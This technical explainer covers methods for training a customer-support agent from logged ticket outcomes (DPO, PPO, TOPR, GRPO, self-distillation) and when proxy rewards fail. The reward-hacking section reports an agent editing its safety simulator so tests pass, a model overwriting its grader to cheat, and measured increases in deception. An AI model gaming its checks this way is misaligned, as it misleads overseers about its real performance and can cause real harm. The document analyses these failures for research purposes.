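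All the weights are positive, so the model still learns to imitate failures, though weakly, and never learns to avoid anything. The method also needs a baseline that reflects difficulty, because a single average for the whole log would reintroduce the confounding.

*AgentBrew* (2026) instead weights individual actions, without using any recorded outcome. It first infers an instruction that each logged trajectory would have satisfied, based on what the trajectory achieved. A ticket on which the agent located the parcel but never paid the refund could become a good example of "find out where this parcel is". The method then credits each action by how much information the action adds about that instruction, and uses the credits as weights in the training objective. This recovers data that a filter would discard. But the inferred instruction may be something no customer wanted, and learning to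 follow it may not make the model better at handling refunds.

### Contrasting good and bad outputs

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses failures by pairing them with successes. For a better output $y_w$ and a worse output $y_l$ on the same ticket, it maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

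The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model before this training, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The objective is to raise the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. The curve flattens as the gap grows, so a pair that the model already separates well has little effect on training.

The objective depends only on how likely the good reply is relative to the bad one, so it can improve even when the good reply becomes less likely, as Le Roux and colleagues point out. Suppose training halves the probability of the good reply and cuts that of the bad one to a tenth. The ratio of the good reply's probability to the bad one's is now five times as high, so the objective has improved, but the agent writes the good reply half as often. The lost probability has gone to replies outside the pair.

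A ticket log has no pairs of replies to compare, because the retailer sent each customer only one. The retailer could match a resolved ticket with a similar one that failed, but the comparison might then reflect differences between the customers rather than the replies. It could also generate a second reply and have a person or a model judge the two, but then the reward would be an opinion rather than a logged outcome.

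*Kahneman–Tversky optimization* (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses, needs only a label of good or bad on each output. It maximizes the average of

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_{+}\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho-z)\big)&\text{if } y \text{ is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_{-}\,\sigma\big(\beta(z-\rho)\big)&\text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}\qquad \rho=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

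where $z$ estimates how far the model has moved from the reference on average. A good output should have gained more probability than that average drift, and a bad one less. The two $\lambda$ values let the retailer compensate for having three times as many resolved tickets as failed ones. This suits a ticketing system better than DPO does, but a success on an easy ticket counts as much as a success on a hard one. KTO has no baseline for the difficulty of the ticket, so it can reinforce the wrong habit for the same reason that raw success rates mislead.

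### Optimizing against a reward model

The methods so far can only raise or lower the probability of text that already exists. A reward model $\hat r$ can also score new replies. The standard objective subtracts a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the agent's probabilities move away from the reference model's:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

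Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, give two reasons for the penalty: it discourages reward hacking and it preserves fluent language. The objective has an exact solution, which Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, also build on:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

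The best policy is the reference policy with each output's probability scaled according to its reward. Suppose the reference policy checks the order first 40 percent of the time, and the reward model correctly predicts success rates of 81 percent for checking first and 70 percent for refunding immediately. The best policy then checks first 67 percent of the time with $\beta=0.1$ and over 99 percent of the time with $\beta=0.02$. An output with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero regardless of its reward.

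*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) is the usual algorithm for approaching this solution. The agent writes a batch of replies, the reward model scores them, and several small updates follow before the next batch. With $w=\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$, where $\mu$ is now the model that wrote the batch, PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(w\,A,\;\mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

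At the common setting $\epsilon=0.2$, a good output stops affecting training once it has become 20 percent more likely, and a bad output once it has become 20 percent less likely. In practice, the algorithm calculates the ratio separately for each token, and another network, the critic, estimates the baseline. The retailer would have to run the agent, a reference copy, a reward model and a critic.

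Clipping does not reliably keep the model within the permitted range. Ritter and colleagues observe that the first update on each batch starts from a ratio of exactly 1, so clipping does not limit it. A large first update can move the model well outside the range, and clipping cannot then bring it back. The reward model is the larger concern, because training reinforces whatever scores highly, including replies that the reward model overrates.

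### Why failures can wreck the model

*Policy gradient* methods dispense with the reward model and apply the observed reward directly. The oldest, REINFORCE, changes the weights in the direction

$$r\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

where $\nabla\log\pi$ is the change in weights that would raise the output's log-probability fastest. A positive reward makes the output more likely and a negative reward makes it less likely. The rule is correct when the current model produced the output. The tempting shortcut is to run it on an old log.

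Score each success +1 and each failure −1. On average, the shortcut then maximizes

$$\sum_{\text{successes}}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)\;-\sum_{\text{failures}}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)$$

The left-hand sum cannot exceed zero, as in filtered imitation, but the right-hand sum can grow without limit. Raising the probability of a short successful reply from 50 percent to 100 percent gains 0.69, and that reply can then contribute nothing more. Cutting the probability of a failed reply from 10 percent to 1 percent gains 2.3, and each further tenfold cut gains another 2.3. The optimizer can therefore keep increasing the total by making improbable failures even less probable. This drives some of the model's internal scores towards minus infinity by changing weights that also produce every other reply.

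On-policy training avoids this problem because a model that has nearly stopped producing a bad reply also stops receiving penalties for it. But a bad reply in a log stays there, and each pass over the data penalizes it again. Le Roux and colleagues used this naive rule to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose, then collapsed. By the end, most outputs were so degenerate that they lacked even the phrase that introduces the final answer.

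If a retailer scores failures 0 instead of −1, they cause no update, and REINFORCE becomes filtered imitation again. But engineers normally subtract a baseline, and once the retailer subtracts its average success rate of 0.765, every failure scores −0.765 and the problem of negative scores returns. Le Roux and colleagues prove that, on off-policy data, lowering the baseline pulls the model towards the logged data and raising it pushes the model away. To guarantee stability through the baseline alone, the retailer would have to lower it until no ticket had a negative score, and would lose what the model could learn from failures.

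### Why full importance weights fail on long outputs

Importance weights should in principle solve this, because a failure that the current model would hardly ever produce then has hardly any effect. In the earlier calculation the weights never exceeded 6, because they concerned one choice between two behaviours. For a whole output the weight is a product over tokens:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

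Suppose the new model gives each token a probability 5 percent higher than the old model did. Over 200 tokens, about the length of a support email, the ratio is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. If each token is 5 percent less likely, the ratio is about 1 in 28,500. Two emails can therefore differ in weight by a factor of several hundred million even though the two models' probabilities for each token differ by only 5 percent, and a single email will dominate the update.

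Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, note that the variance of these weights typically grows exponentially with length, and they set the approach aside as impractical for language models. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps part of the approach, the product of ratios up to each token, which theory requires. It adds a control on the product's variance and clipping limits that change with length.

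Other methods replace the product with a less extreme value. PPO and similar methods use each token's own ratio, which stays near 1 but doesn't account for how the probability of the earlier text has changed. GSPO, which *EPIC* (2026) describes, takes the geometric mean of the ratios across the response. In the example, this gives 1.05 instead of 17,000, but it assigns the same value to every token. Like capping the weights, these methods add some bias.

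### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

The method that gives Le Roux and colleagues' paper its title, TOPR for short, treats successes and failures differently. Its update direction is

$$\sum_{r(y)\ge 0}\mu(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\;+\sum_{r(y)<0}\mu(y)\,\min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\,1\right)r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

Successful replies get the full imitation update, with no importance weight. The update against a failed reply is multiplied by the importance weight, capped at 1, so the ratio of 17,000 becomes 1. When a failed reply has become a tenth as likely as it was under the old agent, the update against it has a tenth of its original strength, and it approaches zero as the reply's probability does.

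Successes and failures are weighted differently because a truncated weight on successes would give almost no reinforcement to good replies that the model rarely writes, which need it most. For failures, the lower limit of the weight has to be zero. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective is then bounded, and that any higher limit makes it unbounded.

The tests of TOPR used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set from competitions. The Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong. As the model diverged during training from the version that had written the solutions, naive REINFORCE collapsed, and PPO stopped improving because clipping kept most of the data from affecting the model. DPO did better but still scored well below TOPR. Training on only the correct solutions was stable but clearly worse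 than TOPR. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the share of problems that the model solved on the first try.

Importance weights without truncation did as well as TOPR under the default settings, which capped the size of each update. The researchers then loosened that cap and trained on a dataset with 60 percent failures. TOPR still improved on the original model, but the untruncated version produced bad reasoning in 31 percent of its answers, up from 12 percent before training.

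The best results came when successes made up only 10 to 20 percent of the effective training data. A baseline can produce such a mix from any log. In the retailer's log, where 76.5 percent of tickets succeeded, scores of +1 and −1 with a baseline of 0.9 would give each success a weight of 0.1 and each failure a weight of 1.9, so successes would make up about 15 percent of the total weight. The retailer probably should not do this, because a failed ticket, unlike a wrong answer in arithmetic, may not be caused by what the model wrote. If a ticket failed because the courier lost a replacement kettle, a heavy weight on that failure would teach the agent to avoid a reply that was fine.

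Another method, Anna Karenina sampling, keeps one correct solution per problem and fills the rest of the batch with varied wrong ones. Over several rounds on GSM8K, it reached 79.6 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for ordinary sampling.

In all these experiments, the model being trained wrote its own training data at the start of each round. Le Roux and colleagues say that data from another source would pose numerical challenges. By the arithmetic above, if a different model produced the logs, the ratio for a long failed ticket will often start close to zero. The failure then has almost no effect on training, and TOPR is reduced to filtered imitation.

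*BAPO* (2025) found a similar asymmetry when adjusting PPO's clipping limits. Admitting more low-probability tokens from good outputs improved performance, while admitting more from bad outputs reduced it and made the model's outputs lose variety faster.

### Stable updates without importance weights

Cao and colleagues find only two ways, within a broad class of off-policy updates, to make the best policy a resting point, where the update stops changing it. One is to use the full product of ratios. The other is to combine a KL penalty with a baseline equal to the average penalized reward on the task.

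In the refund example, at the best policy for $\beta=0.1$, checking first has a reward of 0.81 and a penalty of 0.051, which leaves 0.759. Refunding at once has a reward of 0.70, but it is less likely than under the reference, so its penalty is negative and adds 0.059, which also gives 0.759. The penalty therefore makes the net reward equal for every behaviour, so all advantages are zero and the update leaves the policy unchanged, no matter which policy produced the data.

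Their guarantee for this method requires a log that covers whatever any candidate policy might do. They show that shifting the baseline by a constant can relax this, so that the log need only cover the policy the organization hopes to match. The shift makes the method pessimistic about poorly covered behaviour. For rewards of 1 and 0, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that with a success rate $p$ and a shift $\delta$, a success has a weight of $1-p-\delta$ and a failure has a weight of $-(p+\delta)$, so a negative $\delta$ makes successes count more and failures count less. TOPR worked best with the opposite, a failure-heavy mix, which it can tolerate because truncation already limits the harm that each failure can do.

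Ritter and colleagues turn the same theory into a regression. For $G$ attempts at one task, their method, OAPL, minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\mu(y_i\mid x)}-\big(r_i-\hat V(x)\big)\right)^2,\qquad \hat V(x)=\beta\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r_i/\beta}$$

For four attempts with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 and $\beta=1$, $\hat V$ is 0.62, and the loss is smallest when each success is 1.46 times as likely as it was under $\mu$ and each failure 0.54 times as likely. Each failure therefore has a target probability, and pushing its probability below that target increases the loss. The method kept working when the model in training was more than 400 updates ahead of the one that generated the data.

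Training is rarely on-policy to begin with, according to their paper, because the program that serves a model to users and the program that trains it can compute different probabilities for the same text from identical weights. The logged probabilities therefore have to come from the serving program rather than being recomputed later.

Researchers still disagree about how much the importance ratio matters. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, in common training set-ups, stability comes from limiting how far each update can move the model, and that the ratio's correction for stale data is unnecessary. The data in those set-ups are usually only slightly stale, so the result is weaker evidence that an organization training on last year's tickets can omit the correction.

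### Comparing several attempts at one task

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, replaces PPO's critic with a simple comparison. The model attempts the same task $G$ times, and the advantage of each attempt is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the agent attempts a rebuilt kettle ticket four times, with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token gets its attempt's advantage, within PPO's clipping limits. If three of the four attempts succeed, each success gets +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. Some versions don't divide by the standard deviation, so the first group's advantages would be +0.5 for each success and −0.5 for each failure.

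Because all four attempts concern the same ticket, difficulty cancels out. This is the comparison that the raw log could not provide.

When all the attempts in a group have the same result, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If rebuilt tickets succeeded at the rates in the log, this would happen in about 68 percent of groups of four on easy tickets and about 13 percent on hard ones. An agent that never succeeds also learns nothing. Clay and colleagues tested how rare success affects learning by rewarding models only for producing one particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5 percent of the time made no progress for some 40 steps and then learned to do so, while a smaller model that produced it about 0.5 percent of the time never learned. They also found that partial credit for near misses can teach behaviour the model almost never shows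 at the start.

A production log usually holds one attempt per task, so the mean equals the reward and the advantage is always zero. Grouping replies to four different customers would bring back the confounding, since a reply could score +1 just because its ticket was easy.

The retailer therefore has to create the groups, either in rebuilt environments or by generating several new replies to each old message. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) uses the second method, sampling several responses to each conversation in a company's logs and scoring them with a reward function derived from those logs. These scores are estimates, with the same weakness as any reward model's, and the customer's later messages in the log still respond to the old agent's reply.

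### Updating the live model

An organization can also train on new attempts as they arrive. The importance weight is then 1, the REINFORCE rule is correct without adjustment, and training stops penalizing a failure once the model stops repeating it. Because there is no group of attempts to compare, the baseline has to come from other requests or from a critic, and the signal is noisy. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, needs large batches to see progress and completes its loop in about five hours to keep the data on-policy.

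A refund desk can't update its agent that fast, because tickets are held for 14 days before their rewards arrive. If the agent changes every night, the version that handled a ticket will be 14 versions old by then. The retailer can update about once a fortnight, reward an outcome that is known before the ticket settles, or accept that its "live" data are off-policy.

Clipping, one of the usual safeguards, also has no effect when fresh data keep the ratio at exactly 1. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* points this out and proposes LGPO, which limits updates according to the likelihoods themselves. A KL penalty or small update steps can also keep the model from changing too much.

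### Learning from written feedback

A customer's message such as "You told me the money was on its way, but my order page shows no refund" contains much more information than a status of "reopened," which is a single bit. Several methods from 2026 use such text by relying on models' existing ability to correct an answer after reading a complaint about it.

In *hindsight self-distillation*, the same model plays two parts. The student has only the original conversation in its input, and the teacher has the customer's follow-up message $o$ as well. Neither writes anything new. The algorithm takes the reply that the customer received and compares the two probabilities for each token:

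$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,o,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the student gives "on its way" a probability of 0.6, which falls to 0.15 when the complaint is added to the context. The advantage is −1.4, and training makes the phrase less likely in such conversations. Tokens that the complaint does not affect have advantages near zero, so training assigns credit to particular words rather than the whole ticket. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks for a more formal draft email, and training penalizes words such as "Hey" and "Quick".

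Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues developed the method, SDPO, in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) for tasks such as programming, where feedback comes from an error message instead of a customer. SDPO adds little training time because scoring existing text is much faster than generating more. It can also learn from a group in which every attempt failed, where GRPO has no signal. The teacher changes whenever the student does, which can make training unstable, so the researchers make the teacher change more slowly.

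Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted SDPO to learn from logged conversations. The logs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and lacked the token probabilities needed to compute importance weights, so they applied the formula to the logged replies and accepted the bias. Performance improved modestly on most tests, whereas plain imitation of the same kind of data had made a model worse. The smallest model got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. The method suits stronger models better because it depends on how well the model interprets complaints.

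The method would have two problems at a refund desk. Satisfied customers tend to say nothing, so most of the text would come from dissatisfied ones. Customers' wishes also differ from the retailer's, and Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, the method maximizes the hidden reward of the user who is typing. If a customer outside the return window writes "just refund me anyway", the teacher may well become more likely to approve the refund, and the student will learn to do the same. The researchers warn that the method by itself cannot distinguish benign feedback from attempts to steer the model, and suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt.

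*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) also proves that a student can fail to improve when it is trained to match a teacher that earns a higher average reward. In a refund case, for example, the teacher might see from the complaint that the parcel was lost and offer a replacement at once. The student doesn't know this, so it might learn to offer replacements to everyone. The paper also proves that comparing tokens one at a time can lead to an inferior policy, because early decisions aren't penalized for problems they cause later. Its remedy, DistIL, passes later disagreements back to earlier steps.

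*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) found that environmental feedback alone brought agents only modest gains, and proposes that the model also learn to predict the feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model write a second attempt after reading a critique, and trains it to produce that improved answer the first time. In *H²SD* (2026), a stronger model writes a hint about the problem. A frozen copy of the original model receives the hint in its input and serves as the teacher for failed attempts.

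*Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor used hints to train its commercial coding model, which is built on the open-weight Kimi K2.5. An attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single mistake barely changes the final reward. For example, an agent might call a tool that does not exist, get a "Tool not found" error and carry on successfully. The training system goes back to the message containing the mistake and inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. These probabilities serve as the teacher, and a KL loss moves the student, which has no hint, towards them for that message only. Cursor also applies ordinary reinforcement learning to the whole attempt during the same training.

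Cursor says it used this for behaviour ranging from coding style to how the model communicates, but reports no comparison with and without the hints. For the refund agent, the hint might be "Look up the order before promising money", inserted where the agent made the promise. This could fix the habit faster than training on thousands of ticket statuses. However, whoever writes the hint now decides what counts as better, and the recorded outcome may only help to locate the mistake.

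### Requirements and weaknesses of each method

| Method | What it needs | How it uses failures | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered imitation | Text of successful attempts | Discards them | Copies the old agent's limits and any confounding in the log |
| Advantage-weighted imitation | Rewards and a baseline for each kind of task | Copies them faintly | Cannot push away from bad behaviour; a poor baseline brings confounding back |
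| DPO | A better and a worse output for the same task | Lowers them relative to successes | Logs rarely hold pairs; the good output can also become less likely |
| KTO | One good or bad label per output | Lowers them, with fading force | Ignores how hard each task was |
| Reward model with PPO | Enough outcomes to train a predictor, plus several models in memory | Through the predictor | Training exploits the predictor's errors |
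| Naive off-policy REINFORCE | Outputs and rewards | Pushes them down without limit | The model collapses |
| Full importance weights | Exact tokens and their logged probabilities | Weights them by current likelihood | Weights explode or vanish on long outputs |
| TOPR | Exact tokens and their logged probabilities | Pushes them down, with fading force | Failures drop out if a very different model wrote the log |
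| OAPL | Several attempts per task and their logged probabilities | Moves them to a definite lower probability | Logs rarely hold several attempts |
| GRPO | Several attempts per task, usually in a rebuilt environment | Pushes them below the group average | No signal when all attempts end alike |
| Live on-policy updates | Fast outcomes and heavy traffic | Pushes them down until the model stops producing them | Slow outcomes make the data off-policy |
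| Hindsight self-distillation | Written feedback or hints | Lowers the particular words that the feedback counts against | Follows the wishes of whoever wrote the feedback; a better teacher need not improve the student |

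## Why a rising success measure can hide a falling result

All of these algorithms raise whatever number the retailer gives them. A ticket's status is a *proxy measure*, a recorded quantity that stands in for a hard-to-observe goal, in this case solving the customer's problem. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. That is too sweeping, since businesses routinely steer by imperfect measures and often do well. There are now several partial answers to the question of when the law applies.

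### A hundred support chats

Suppose two versions of the refund agent each handle 100 similar chats. As before, the log counts a chat as resolved when the customer stops replying.

| | Problem fixed | Customer gives up | Escalated to an employee | Score in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 60 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Second policy | 55 | 30 | 15 | 85 |

The first policy hands hard cases to an employee, while the second asks the customer for another photograph of the kettle, and many customers give up. Customers stop writing whether their problem was fixed or they gave up, so both outcomes earn a reward of 1. The second policy therefore scores 15 points higher than the first despite fixing 5 fewer problems, and training on this reward favours it.

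The real loss is probably larger, because employees solve some of the escalated chats. If they solve 80 percent, the first policy leads to 84 solved problems in total and the second to 67.

Giving partial credit for escalation doesn't solve the problem. At half a point per escalation, the scores become 85 and 92.5, and the second policy stays ahead until an escalation earns more than a fix. The problem remains because the retailer gives credit for abandoned chats, and the status doesn't distinguish them from fixed ones.

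### Luck, unusual behaviour and interference

Part of any high score is luck. If a retailer tries 20 versions of its agent on 100 chats each, and every version has a true resolution rate of 70 percent, the best score will typically be about 78 percent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out the simplest case, in which the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. If quality and noise vary equally, a version that scores ten points above average is about five points better than average. A higher score still means a better agent on average, so this kind of luck cannot explain a drop from 60 fixes to 55.

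A drop can occur when the link between score and quality holds only for ordinary behaviour. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned that longer answers are better, which is true of the answers it was trained on but stops being true as answers grow. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) puts numbers on a similar case. This 2026 paper imagines a model with three possible replies:

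| | How often the model gives it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Reply 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Reply 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Reward and quality are strongly correlated (0.88) across the model's usual output, but the reply with the highest reward has the lowest quality of the three.

The agent's output can also change the measurement itself. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent for an electricity grid that is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such manipulation, but by 2026 laboratories routinely found it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi,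 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, includes a small model that could overwrite the program grading it. The model ended up cheating in 99.9 percent of attempts and solving 1.2 percent of the tasks. Cursor and Meta have also found reward hacks in live products, and laboratory tests have measured increases in deception.

The give-up example combines the last two causes. Under the first policy, the problem was fixed in 60 of the 70 cases where the user was silent, compared with 55 of 85 under the second. Silence became weaker evidence of a fix because the agent was discouraging the messages that the log relied on to identify unfixed problems.

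### When no loophole can exist

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy would be safe to optimize regardless of the path training took. They call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true goal, as happens with the two refund policies.

A reward can leave something out without being hackable. In one example, a robot can clean three equally important rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is not hackable, but one that counts only the attic is, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

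That robot can only clean a room or leave it, but a language model's probabilities can shift by any small amount, which leaves almost no unhackable proxies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include a policy and every slight variation of it, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true goal does or give them all the same score.

For simplicity, suppose the agent can choose a policy at random before each chat, so it can mix the best and worst policies in any proportion. Any other policy scores the same as one of these mixtures on the proxy, and the same as one of them on the true goal. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one measure and lower on the other, so the proxy is hackable. An unhackable proxy must therefore rank all policies in the same order as the true goal.

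The problem is easier when the list of policies is finite, as when a retailer chooses among five finished versions of its agent. There is then always some informative, unhackable proxy that differs from the true goal, provided that the policies' patterns of behaviour are varied enough. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition. The theorem only proves that such a proxy exists, and ticket status may not be one.

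The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies wrongly, even if training would never produce a policy close to either one.

### What a correlation guarantees

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more practical test. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true goal on the old policy's behaviour, and reward hacking as doing worse on the true goal than the old policy did. In one traffic simulation, average speed was a good proxy for short commutes until the trained cars began blocking the on-ramps. Highway traffic sped up, but the cars on the ramps were stuck there.

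They prove a lower limit on the true result:

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\Delta R$ and $\Delta\tilde R$ are the changes in the true reward and in the proxy. The two $\sigma$ values are the standard deviations of these rewards under the old policy, and $r$ is their correlation under that policy. $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. The theorem assumes that the new policy does only things the old one sometimes did.

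The formula applies to the refund example if the three endings are treated as the situations. Under the first policy $r$ is 0.80, and moving to the second gives a $\chi^2$ of 0.48. With these values, the formula allows the share of fixed problems to fall by up to 5.3 points, and the share falls by 5. A third policy also scores 85 but fixes 73 problems, loses 12 customers and escalates 15 chats. It keeps fixed and abandoned chats in nearly their old proportion, so $\chi^2$ is only 0.11. The formula then guarantees a gain of at least 8 points in the share of fixed problems, and the share rises by 13.

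In the log, the second and third policies look identical, with 85 silent chats and 15 escalations each. A retailer that calculated $\chi^2$ from ticket statuses would get 0.11 for both and wrongly conclude that the second policy was sure to help. Instead, the retailer has to compare what the agents do, such as how often they ask for another photograph.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested penalties based on this idea. The usual KL penalty in RLHF compares the probabilities of individual actions, while theirs compares the situations that the policies reach. The two are equivalent for a single chatbot reply but can differ greatly over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Training without a penalty lowered the true reward from the old policy's −72.6 to −599 (in thousands). The per-action KL penalty gave −73.4, no better than the old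 policy, and their $\chi^2$ penalty gave −47.6. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes any one action, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. An agent that handles a refund over ten turns could drift in the same way.

### Rare, enormous errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy as the true value plus an error and ask whether a KL penalty can control the error. The answer depends on how likely extreme errors are. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of larger and larger values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the original model, but no more true value than that model.

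A retailer that rewards a model for recorded sales could have a similar problem. Suppose one in a billion of the old policy's replies triggers a glitch that records a \$1 million order. A new policy that gives this reply once in 10,000 chats adds \$100 to the average recorded sale. Its KL divergence from the old policy is only about 0.001, so the penalty would hardly reduce its reward.

The opposite result needs stronger assumptions. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, gradually relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. Even when they searched for strings of text with unusually high scores, using the best one in 1 percent of replies would have increased KL divergence by 13.35 and reward by 0.026. Financial returns, by contrast,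 are known to be heavy-tailed. Capping the reward removes the danger, but it also removes the agent's incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

A resolved-or-not label cannot have a heavy tail, since it is never above 1. The give-up example still goes wrong because the label's errors are not independent of true value. The logged score is too high only when the agent has failed to help.

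### Over-optimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured the problem directly. Human judgements were too expensive, so they let a large reward model play the part of the human judges, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimized language models against the small ones. The small model's score kept climbing. The large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the large model's score followed

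$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d)\quad\text{or}\quad R=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The first formula describes *best-of-n* and the second describes reinforcement learning. Best-of-n means writing $n$ drafts and keeping the one with the highest score. In both formulas, $\alpha$ controls the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline. The best-of-n curve, chosen using results with up to 1,000 drafts, correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Bigger reward models and more data reduced the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

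The judge in these experiments was a model, so the curves do not measure any gap between the judge's scores and what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which do not use a separate reward model, so dropping that model does not avoid the problem.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the amount of data matters, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

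$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further from the starting model brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. Adding data also brings steeply diminishing returns. By the formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40 percent. The shape of the predicted curve fitted the experiments well across that range, even when noise reversed a third of the labels. But the experiments involved selecting or reweighting existing replies rather than training a model, and used comparisons rather than ticket outcomes, so a retailer should rely more on the shape of the curve than on any particular number.

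### What the usual defences catch

A KL penalty works when bad behaviour is very unusual, but it does little when a small change is enough to produce that behaviour. The KL divergence between the two refund policies, measured on the three endings alone, is 0.18, slightly less than the divergence from picking the better of two drafts. With $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is 0.018, against a gain in reward of 0.15. The full transcripts may differ more than the endings do, which would raise the penalty, but perhaps not by enough to offset the gain.

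In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. It is hard to know when to stop from the proxy alone, because it keeps rising after the true score peaks. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious stopping rule in simulated environments. The rule prevented the decline every time, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward. A retailer can also stop, collect fresh labels on the new agent's behaviour, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a given distance into $k$ such rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final score, though it doesn't reduce the effect of luck.

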